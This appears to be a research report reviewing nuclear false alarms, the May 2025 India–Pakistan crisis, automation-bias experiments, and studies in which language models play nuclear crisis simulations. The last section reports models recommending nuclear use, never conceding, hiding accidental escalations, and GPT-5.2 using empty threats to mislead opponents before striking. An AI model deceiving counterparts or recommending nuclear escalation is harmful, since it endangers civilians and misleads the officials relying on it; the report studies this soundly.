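On January 25, 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket climbing from the Norwegian coast. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but on radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the crews.

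The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the operators could see that the rocket was heading out to sea, away from Russia. The flight lasted about 24 minutes. This incident is the single case of restraint behind the 33 per cent in Barrett and colleagues' model. Some specialists doubt that Yeltsin or his advisers ever believed Russia was under attack. If they didn't, the incident is weak evidence of what a leader who did believe it would do.

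The radar and tracking worked, but a letter was not forwarded properly. Relations between Moscow and Washington were unusually good, so everyone had a strong reason to expect an innocent explanation.

### India's accidental missile launch

On March 9, 2022, an Indian crew accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew for about seven minutes and crashed 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. India later dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure.

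The two armies have a hotline between their directors general of military operations, but India did not use it to warn Pakistan promptly. Pakistan's military announced the crash on March 10, and India did not publicly admit the accident until March 11. A 2005 agreement requires the two countries to notify each other of ballistic missile tests but does not cover cruise missiles.

Pakistan's reasons for holding back have to be partly inferred. Its air force said it had tracked the missile from launch, so it knew there was only one. The missile came down in a few minutes without exploding, and the ceasefire in Kashmir had held for a year. According to press reports, Pakistan prepared a similar strike in return but dropped the idea because something about the launch looked wrong. If so, officers' judgement prevented retaliation while the official channel went unused. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan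 Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) points out that the same accident during a conflict could have looked like a deliberate attack.

### Four days in May 2025

That conflict came three years later. On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, most of them tourists. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India then suspended a river-sharing treaty that had stayed in force through every earlier crisis. Shortly after midnight on May 7, India attacked nine sites in Pakistan that it said belonged to terrorist groups. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), an early reconstruction by the political scientist Christopher Clary, finds evidence that Pakistan shot down up to four Indian aircraft within hours.

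Each side could have claimed a success and stopped there. But the next night India reported Pakistani drones and missiles at 15 places, and in the morning it struck air defence sites in Pakistan. India presented the strikes as a response in kind. Pakistan had publicly denied sending any drones, so to most Pakistanis the strikes looked like a second unprovoked attack. By the following night, the number of reported locations in India had risen to 36, according to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*.

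The worst escalation and the ceasefire fell within a single day. The times below are Pakistani, and some are approximate.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 9, 9 p.m. | US Vice President JD Vance telephones India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn of a dramatic escalation |
| May 10, 1:45 a.m. | Pakistan's military spokesman says that India has fired six missiles, all of which landed in India |
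| 2:30 a.m. | Indian missiles hit Nur Khan air base, one of at least 11 targets that night |
| 7:30 a.m. | Reuters, citing the military, reports that Pakistan's prime minister has called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees nuclear weapons |
| Just before 8 a.m. | US Secretary of State Marco Rubio speaks to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir |
| 8:45 a.m. | Pakistan's director general of military operations calls his Indian counterpart, who does not answer |
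| By 10:30 a.m. | Pakistan's defence minister says no such meeting was scheduled |
| 12:45 p.m. | The two directors general speak briefly |
| 3 p.m. | They agree on a ceasefire |

Pakistan also fired short-range ballistic missiles at India that night, and the order of events is still unclear. According to the Stimson Center account, neither side could have been sure whose turn it was to strike. No evidence supports the spokesman's claim about six missiles. It may have been a pretext for Pakistan's own launches, or an honest misreading of signs that an Indian attack was coming. Anyone who believed it would have thought India had started the night's missile exchange.

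There were fewer nuclear signals than in many earlier crises between the two countries. The most open one was the meeting that was announced and then denied. Washington was alarmed before that announcement and before the strike on Nur Khan, so neither can explain Vance's call. American officials said only that they had alarming intelligence. It may have concerned missile launch preparations or a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces, but outsiders do not know.

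Nur Khan is about a mile from the headquarters that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations. Retired Indian officers told McClafferty, who interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials, that India was not aiming at nuclear facilities, though one said the location signaled that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. Pakistani leaders could have seen the strike as a rehearsal for a decapitation strike. Pakistan's foreign minister later said it "left us with no option but to retaliate", BusinessWorld reported. The episode closely fits the conditions for inadvertent escalation, although nuclear escalation did not follow. A 1988 agreement forbids the two countries to attack each other's nuclear installations, and both seem to have kept to it, but it does not protect an air base near a nuclear headquarters.

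**Outside mediation** helped bring about the ceasefire, although India denies it. On May 8 Vance had called the war "fundamentally none of our business". A day later he and Rubio were calling both capitals, and Rubio seems to have secured Pakistan's agreement to a ceasefire and passed it on to India. India insisted that any proposal come through the military hotline, and the two militaries then settled the final terms over it. Both sides had kept using the hotline during the fighting, unlike in some earlier crises, when it went unused. But they could use it to settle a ceasefire only once political leaders wanted one, and for several hours on May 10 calls on it achieved nothing.

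**False reports** came from many sources. Deepfakes, or AI-made imitations of real people, showed Indian officials apologising and Pakistani leaders conceding defeat. Indian television channels falsely reported the fall of Islamabad and an attack on Karachi. Rumours spread that India had hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills and that radiation was leaking, and at least one video offered as proof came from another conflict. Nazir and Imtiaz, citing another commentary, add that AI-made audio of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated on May 10. Neither of the two detailed reconstructions mentions the audio, so this claim needs better evidence.

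No one has shown that a fabricated clip changed a decision by either government. The false statements closest to the decisions came from official spokesmen, and television was effective at spreading made-up stories that didn't need AI. Still, Pakistani officers reportedly used the hotline on the morning of May 10 to ask about an imminent attack on Karachi's port. If this is true, commanders were checking a rumour with the enemy, which is a good use of a hotline but works only if the other side answers.

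AI's military role in the May 2025 conflict is also unclear. Nazir and Imtiaz cite an Indian officer's claim that an AI targeting system was 94 per cent accurate, but they don't say what counted as accurate. Drones and cruise missiles made the conflict fast and let both sides attack without sending pilots across the border, but most of what these weapons did needed little AI. People made the important decisions, such as striking near a nuclear headquarters and denying a drone attack. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI's military effects depend more on organisations than on any single model, and the conflict is consistent with that view.

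### Better detectors and worse staff

The table gives a judgement, made with hindsight, of what two changes would have done in each case.

| Case | With a better detector | With a frightened or inexperienced staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NORAD, 1979 | No change, because the sensors were right; a program comparing them with the screens could have saved minutes | Officers might have trusted a screen that matched their training |
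| NORAD, 1980 | No change, because the fault was in the messages | A longer and higher-level alert, but probably no launch |
| Soviet satellite, 1983 | No alarm | A report of an attack to the leadership |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Little change, because the question was what NATO intended | An American alert that seemed to confirm Soviet fears |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Perhaps a faster answer, though a forwarded letter would have prevented the alarm | A more confident warning to Yeltsin |
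| Indian missile, 2022 | Little change, because Pakistan tracked the missile | Possibly retaliation before anyone had examined the wreckage |
| India and Pakistan, 2025 | Better knowledge of who fired first, but not of what an incoming missile carried | Possibly an attack on nuclear command misread as the start of a disarming strike |

The Soviet satellite alarm is the only case in which a better detector would clearly have helped. At NORAD, software that checked other software would have helped more. After 1980, engineers added programs that traced each outgoing message to check that it matched the original data, but GAO reported in 1985 that false events had continued. In the other cases, people had to work out what another government meant, and AI could have helped by more quickly finding a mislaid notice or showing that a video was old, rather than by improving a sensor.

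The staff column is more speculative, because nobody can rerun a crisis with different people. It also leaves out the opposite error, in which staff who have learned to distrust their screens could miss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noticed an "air of confusion" after officers had decided that the June 1980 data were false, and wondered whether those officers would have recognised a real attack that followed.

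### Resilience or luck

Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war during the June 1980 false alarms, and that the human part of the system had corrected the electronic part. Five years later GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" in these incidents. Both assessments can be right, because the senators were judging how close the country had come to a launch, while the auditors were concerned that forces had moved in response to bad data. In a crisis, an opponent might have seen those movements.

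In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy uses the senators' findings to reject the claim that false warnings nearly led to war, which is one argument for scrapping land-based missiles. By contrast, Russia Matters quotes General George Butler, who took over Strategic Air Command in 1991, as saying that we survived the Cold War through skill, luck and divine intervention, mostly the last.

The absence of nuclear war in all seven cases is weak evidence of how risky each one was. If each had carried a one-in-ten chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding it in all seven would have been about 48 per cent. If the risk had been one in 100 each time, that chance would have been 93 per cent. The seven peaceful outcomes therefore favour the lower risk over the higher one by only about two to one. The evidence may be even weaker than that, because if one of the Cold War alarms had led to war, few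 historians would have survived to record the others.

Secrecy distorts the sample further. American computer faults are overrepresented because no other nuclear power has released comparable records. The record also lacks most of the errors that officers quietly corrected, which makes the systems look worse than they were, and most of those that governments hid out of embarrassment, which has the opposite effect.

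A more useful test is whether the outcome would have been the same with different people on duty. In the NORAD alarm of June 1980 it probably would have been, because three separate signs pointed to an error and several command posts could see them. Petrov's case may have ended differently, since another officer could have followed the computer and relied on his superiors to doubt it. Perroots's decision in November 1983 kept American forces calm, but it looks luckier still because he made it without knowing how frightened the Soviet side might have been.

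## Experiments on how people use automation in crises

Researchers can give hundreds of people a machine that is sometimes wrong and count how many follow it, although they cannot find out how other officers would have responded to Petrov's alarm.

### Who follows a wrong machine

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished extensive testing or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

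People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, how often they did so depended on their background in AI, a score combining quiz answers, exposure through news and friends, and experience with programming and AI products. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most.

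Horowitz and Kahn explain the peak in the middle with the "beginner's bubble", a pattern psychologists have found in many subjects. People who know nothing about a technology tend to be wary of it. A little exposure makes them think they understand it before they have seen many of its failures. With more experience they learn when to check it. If this is right, a short introductory course on AI could make a warning officer more prone to automation bias than no course would.

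The evidence for the curve is weaker than the size of the survey suggests. Nobody assigned people to learn about AI, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly, so the top of the scale contained few real experts. Changing an answer was a mistake only when the advice was wrong, and the advice was right about half the time. The survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so the bottom of the scale would contain far fewer people today.

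In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and focused on wrong advice. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
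| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all rounds with an AI adviser | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of rounds in which the AI was wrong (estimated) | 8% | 18% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, share of all rounds with an AI adviser | 44% | 45% |

The middle row matters most here because it estimates how often users are misled when the machine is wrong. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing, whether it was a human or an AI. How well the adviser had been tested made little difference to the young people in the public sample.

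Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the study doesn't show that it does. The public sample answered three years before the cadets did. The cadets were also better at the task to begin with, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, so there is no direct evidence that knowing more about AI protected the cadets. However, the test looked for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curved one.

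The figures in the bottom row probably overstate distrust of AI. Kahn and colleagues say the analysis covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But they counted 1,592 rounds for the public, about what one would expect if they had included every easier round with an AI adviser. Some people counted as not following correct advice may therefore have already given the right answer.

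Real distrust of automation can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2024) reports that players in a tabletop exercise on AI in nuclear command tended to discount information from AI tools and had more confidence in human sources. Officers who did the same in a crisis might ignore software that correctly identified an alarm as false.

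Officers who work with a nuclear warning system for years may trust it more than the cadets trusted their adviser. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The cadets' adviser was wrong about half the time, but a warning officer might see only one serious error in a career, so the 8 per cent rate could be much too low for such officers. The experiment also could not measure the opposite failure, in which people miss something because the machine raised no alarm.

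### Threats that a computer would carry out

A leader may want a rival to believe that a machine is in control. When two countries can destroy each other, a threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. An automated system would carry out the threat anyway, unless somebody programmed it to take that into account. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that automation can therefore make such threats more credible. They compare the situation to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window has a good chance of winning, provided that the other driver sees it.

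Their experiments describe a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks the invading forces with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat. In the other, an AI system would carry it out automatically if Russia's sensors detected NATO launching missiles or deploying strike aircraft.

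| Participants | Expected chance of Russian nuclear use | Support for defying the threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 800 members of the UK public, 2023 | 12 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the UK public, 2024 | Higher with automation | No clear difference |
| 117 UK members of parliament, 2024 | About 39% in both versions | 9 percentage points lower with automation |

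Automation made the threat more believable to the public and made members of parliament more willing to yield, but only the first study found both effects. The later studies used milder wording that didn't say a computer would make the final decision.

The politicians became more willing to back down even though they did not think nuclear use was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimates and wanted to avoid the worst case. Politicians may also find it easier to justify backing down to voters when the threat is unprecedented. The study tested neither explanation. With 117 participants, the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

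Automation did not make the threat irresistible, since between 42 and 47 per cent of people in the first study still supported defying it. Automation also had no significant effect on how threatening the public found Russia, or on their support for military spending or nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected such reactions to be a drawback of making the threat, but any nuclear threat may have alarmed people so much that automation could add little to their alarm.

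The public thought an accident was more likely with automation, a result already cited from *Out of the Loop Again*, an earlier version of this research, but members of parliament saw no significant difference. If other politicians share that view, fear of accidents may discourage automation less than one would hope.

A fully automated system would act on every false alarm. Suppose that on each day of a grave crisis, the system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly detecting a NATO attack. Over 30 days, the chance of a mistaken launch would be about 3 per cent. If a leader made the decision instead and acted on only one false alarm in five, the chance would be about 0.6 per cent. In the Estonian scenario, even correctly detecting a deployment of strike aircraft could lead to disaster, because the aircraft might be deploying for an exercise or to protect NATO territory. A manual override would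 reduce these dangers but weaken the threat, because the rival would know that the leader could still back down.

The experiment made the threat unusually easy to believe by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automated system was on. A real government would have to consider that a leader might announce a system without switching it on. There is also no good precedent for using such a system to protect an invasion. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the Soviet Union built its semi-automatic Dead Hand system to guarantee retaliation.

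### Wargames with human players

The people in these surveys answered alone, whereas leaders usually have advisers. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a three-hour wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. More than half of the players were professionals with at least 15 years of experience. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and seized a border region. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

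The researchers gave some teams a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. They told others that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. A third group had both the weapon and the vulnerability, and a fourth had neither. The game tested the fear that a country will strike first if it thinks its command system is vulnerable. It did not involve AI, but the same fear applies to AI.

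No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, nine of 97 teams did, and all nine had the cyber weapon. Among teams with the cyber weapon, 21 per cent of those without a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, compared with 11 per cent of those with one. Six of the nine teams included a nuclear expert, so expertise did not obviously prevent nuclear use.

Teams that were vulnerable to the cyber weapon but did not have it mostly became more cautious. Together, the results fit half of the strike-or-wait model. A weapon that stops retaliation lowers F, the harm a side suffers if it strikes first, and the teams that had it were more aggressive. The model also suggests that a vulnerable team should expect an attack and be tempted to strike first, which did not happen. But the game's design may have produced some of this caution, because the neighbour's cyber weapon would have blocked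 the vulnerable team's launch orders, and several players said they doubted that their nuclear weapons would work.

Nine teams are too few to say much about how often nuclear use would occur, but the evidence of overconfidence is stronger. Players were given the same caveats about both sides' cyber weapons, yet they tended to trust their own and play down the neighbour's. In the second scenario, about 30 per cent of the teams without a cyber weapon included one in their plans anyway. If leaders think about AI in the same way, they may overrate their own AI's ability to disarm a rival and underrate what the rival's AI can do to them.

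More worryingly, many teams responded to this vulnerability by giving lower-level commanders the authority to launch or by automating retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on the command system. Under that order, a computer failure mistaken for a cyberattack could start a nuclear war.

No opponent responded to the teams' plans, so the game could not show whether one side's precautions would frighten the other. It also tested only a cyber weapon that blocks launch orders. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a later article, argues that attacks that exploit people's trust in their data are the most likely to cause escalation.

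RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame about a conventional conflict fought partly with autonomous systems. Players changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve, and the systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation. The report warns that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict. The game was exploratory, so it shows how such escalation could happen but not how often. To estimate how often, researchers need what War on the Rocks calls analytic games, which control the variables and are run many times.

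*Algorithmic Stability* describes a small experiment of this kind by CSIS, a Washington think tank. In 2023, 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security, advised a fictional country in a crisis with a nuclear rival. One group received an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other was told that these capabilities were unknown. In the first round, the two groups' responses did not differ significantly. Most players combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools.

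CSIS regards this result as evidence against the view that AI inherently causes escalation. The evidence is weak because the experiment varied what players knew about the rival's AI and gave none of them an AI adviser. The experiment also had only about 15 players in each group, so it could reliably detect a difference as large as 25 per cent of one group and 75 per cent of the other choosing an option, but would often miss much smaller differences.

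The discussions were more informative than the statistics. Players who did not know the rival's capabilities used diplomacy more, to learn what those capabilities were. In both groups, some players worried that the rival's AI would misread extra surveillance as preparation for an attack. CSIS also reports that gaps in intelligence about a rival's AI made escalation more likely once fighting had begun.

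### What the players did not have to fear

Participants in these experiments did not risk their lives or jobs. Real fear could make people stick with a machine's answer or, like the crew of the *Vincennes*, reject a correct one, so the measured rates could be too high or too low.

Political pressure, which can affect officials' judgement, was mostly missing too. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment with British parliamentarians and British and American government employees. Public support made them more willing to endorse the first use of nuclear weapons against a country that had none. A leader who controls officials' promotions may well influence them more than the public does.

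The list of options also affects what people choose. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* reports that many people choose not to launch when that option is listed, but most choose some form of retaliation when it isn't. The designers of a decision-support system could therefore influence a nuclear decision by leaving out an option, even if everything else on the screen was accurate.

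None of the AI experiments or wargames described here varied whether a leader punished dissent or chose advisers for loyalty. In Schneider and colleagues' game, the players chose their own roles and could safely object. One player acting as head of state wrote of being "overruled and impeached" for pushing to use nuclear weapons. A personalist leader would be more likely to dismiss the objectors, so the restraint in the game may not carry over to such a government.

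Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments to study what happens when an organisation's procedures call for staff to trust AI more than they should. Researchers could also let some team leaders penalise members who contradict them, then compare how many errors go uncaught with and without penalties, first with a human adviser and then with an AI. If penalties added many more errors with the AI than with the human, that would be evidence that reliance on automation and fear of dissenting make each other worse.

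Such an experiment could also measure whether colleagues make the same mistakes. The three-check calculation relied on an assumption about this. At the cadets' rate of 8 per cent, three officers would all be misled by about one in 2,000 of the machine's errors if they judged independently, but by about one in 12 if the same errors fooled them all. The aircraft experiments can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because each participant worked alone.

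## Experiments with language models in nuclear crises

A language model produces its own advice, whereas in the aircraft experiments the researchers decided in advance whether the adviser would be right. Researchers can put a model through the same crisis thousands of times to see what it recommends. The results range from nuclear use in almost every game to nuclear use in fewer than one answer in 50. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers set up the crisis.

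### The first experiments

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in a 14-day simulation of eight countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the design. In each game, one model played all eight countries, and each country chose daily from 27 kinds of action, from negotiations to nuclear attack. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, others with no crisis. Every model escalated at first, none brought tensions back down over a game, and sudden escalations followed no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only model its developer had not trained further on human ratings of its answers, escalated most.

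In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US–China crisis. The models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted with changes to the scenario. But that game had no nuclear options, as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out. The larger nuclear experiments that followed had no human players for comparison.

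### Payne's tournament

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two invented countries resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with far more warheads and the other with a much larger army.

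In each turn, a model assesses the situation and predicts what its opponent will do. It then announces an intention and chooses an action, which need not match the announcement. Both sides move at the same time. They choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each action has a hidden score for how escalatory it is. The side that picks the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the difference between the two scores. A lead of five points wins the game outright.

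Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a side chose a nuclear action, even a warning, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
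| Games in which it reached or passed the level of a limited nuclear strike | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Actions that matched the announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |

(The wins leave out games that a model played against itself.)

**Deadlines** seemed to have a large effect on the results. Claude's win rate fell from 100 to 33 per cent when the scenario had a deadline, and GPT-5.2's rose from 0 to 75 per cent. GPT-5.2 mostly held back and lost ground without a deadline, but reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in every game that had one. In a contest for mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, wrote that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat", used nuclear weapons and won. Its earlier restraint had misled its opponents. Gemini once noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only another threat on the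 turn when GPT-5.2 struck.

If deadlines had made no difference, the chance that all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall in its eight deadline games was about 3 per cent, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The bigger problem is that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. In one, the leaders were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that defeat would mean the end of the government and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. He reports that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario in early rounds without an enforced deadline, which supports his reading, but he gives no numbers for those rounds.

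**The models never made a concession in about 650 decisions**, although they could choose from eight, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, but his rules partly explain it. A player who concedes loses territory to any opponent who acts more forcefully, and the scoring doesn't count the lives a concession might save. A player can offer a conditional deal in its announcement, but nothing binds the other side to it.

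The scoring less easily explains how the models handled accidents. At least one accident occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Although the prompts invited the models to consider explaining themselves, none told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and opponents tended to treat the accidents as deliberate. By contrast, India did explain its stray missile in 2022, although it was slow to do so.

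### What the 95 per cent counts

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* gives the same figure for "tactical nuclear use", meaning strikes with battlefield weapons. Payne's paper gives 95 per cent in one passage as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting weapons on alert, and in another as the share with tactical nuclear use. Both figures represent 20 of 21 games.

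The headlines refer to the second meaning, but "tactical use" there covers every action with a score of 450 or more. That includes a nuclear strike on a military target, which scores 450, but also threats to destroy cities, which score 850 and 950 and involve no explosion. Payne mentions three such threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. An accident could also turn a threat that scores 350 into a strike. The number of games in which a model deliberately fired a nuclear weapon may therefore be lower than 20, and the published totals do not show by how much.

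The figure is also a share of games, not of decisions. Payne's appendix lists 28 actions at that level that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also taken one on the last turn of every game, the total would be about 11 per cent of all choices. A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, also notes that the models rarely chose these actions. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars in the tournament, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. Gemini chose the third deliberately. The share of games matters more for a real crisis, since a single nuclear strike would be disastrous, but it is a poor guide to what a model will recommend when someone asks it once.

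King's College London's *Shall we play a game* says that opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons, a figure that has been widely repeated. In Payne's paper, however, the 25 per cent covers all nuclear-level actions, including warnings. For actions at or above the level of a limited strike, the paper gives 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another. Both lower figures strengthen Payne's conclusion that nuclear escalation rarely made an opponent back down.

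### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, asked shorter questions far more often. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and added sentences to raise the pressure. Eight models answered every version five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

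In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, from China's Zhipu AI. Picking among the five options at random would give 40 per cent. Almost all of the nuclear recommendations were for threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended a nuclear attack most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

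**Consistency** was poor. Models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, and officials in three offices each ask it once, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one of them gets that recommendation. That official may well assume the model would give the same answer every time.

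The researchers shuffled the options before each run, but an option's position had little effect on answers about escalation. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the randomness with which models choose words. Reducing that randomness would make the answers more alike, but not necessarily better. Gemini, the most consistent model in these scenarios, also recommended nuclear attacks most often.

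The models' answers depended more on which country they were advising than on added sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. The added sentences raised the share of nuclear answers by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models and had no significant effect on the others. Some of the difference between countries may be realistic, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. A model that repeats a country's doctrine could help an outsider predict what that country will do. The same answer is more worrying as advice to the country's own leader, because it would reinforce a policy the leader might need to question.

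Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios but rejected arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. The answer options may partly explain these rejections. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of arms control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

### Changing the language and the instructions

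In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models on a single decision in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Each model advises a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest for resources. Alpha has nuclear weapons ready, its opponent has none, and a launch guarantees victory with no risk of retaliation. The prompt says that Alpha's leaders expect to win and does not mention civilians or morality. Each model answered 30 times in each language and situation.

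| Model and situation | Launches, English | Launches, Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing | 97% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, already winning | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, already winning | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2, already winning | 100% | 97% |

Using Japanese made no clear difference to five of the nine models, which launched in most or nearly all runs whatever the language. Other languages were not reliably safer either. Gemini Pro launched every time in French and Portuguese, even when it was already winning.

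Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. When the model was already winning, it launched in 93 per cent of runs if told to reason in English and 37 per cent if told to reason in Japanese. Without any instruction about reasoning, it launched in 40 per cent, so telling it to write out its analysis in English more than doubled the launch rate in the same crisis.

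Touchent suggests that Japanese vocabulary reflects more of the memory of the atomic bombings. Claude's Japanese answers did mention moral costs and civilian deaths more often. But the word "Hiroshima" appeared in Japanese only once in 8,646 answers, and a Claude model had translated the prompts. The evidence that language changed the decisions is strong for Claude, but Touchent's explanation is still a guess.

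Users can also deliberately push a model towards restraint. Elbaum and Panter replayed the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They lowered its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, and, in separate tests, added short instructions. Each test had ten runs.

| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
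| --- | --- |
| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Instruction to balance goals against risks | 28% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 57% |

With the last instruction, nuclear actions disappeared. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. One small model is weak evidence for that conclusion, and tensions still rose over the 14 days in every version. The study also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals. Still, the improvement was large and took only fifty words of instruction. An equally short instruction could presumably make a model more aggressive.

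### Why the results differ so much

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, so its results show how much depends on the set-up.

| Set-up | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
| --- | --- |
| Touchent: one decision, certain victory, no retaliation | 93–100% of answers |
| Payne, with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Payne, without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues: one question, no score | Under 2% of answers |

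(Payne's figures include the threats against cities.)

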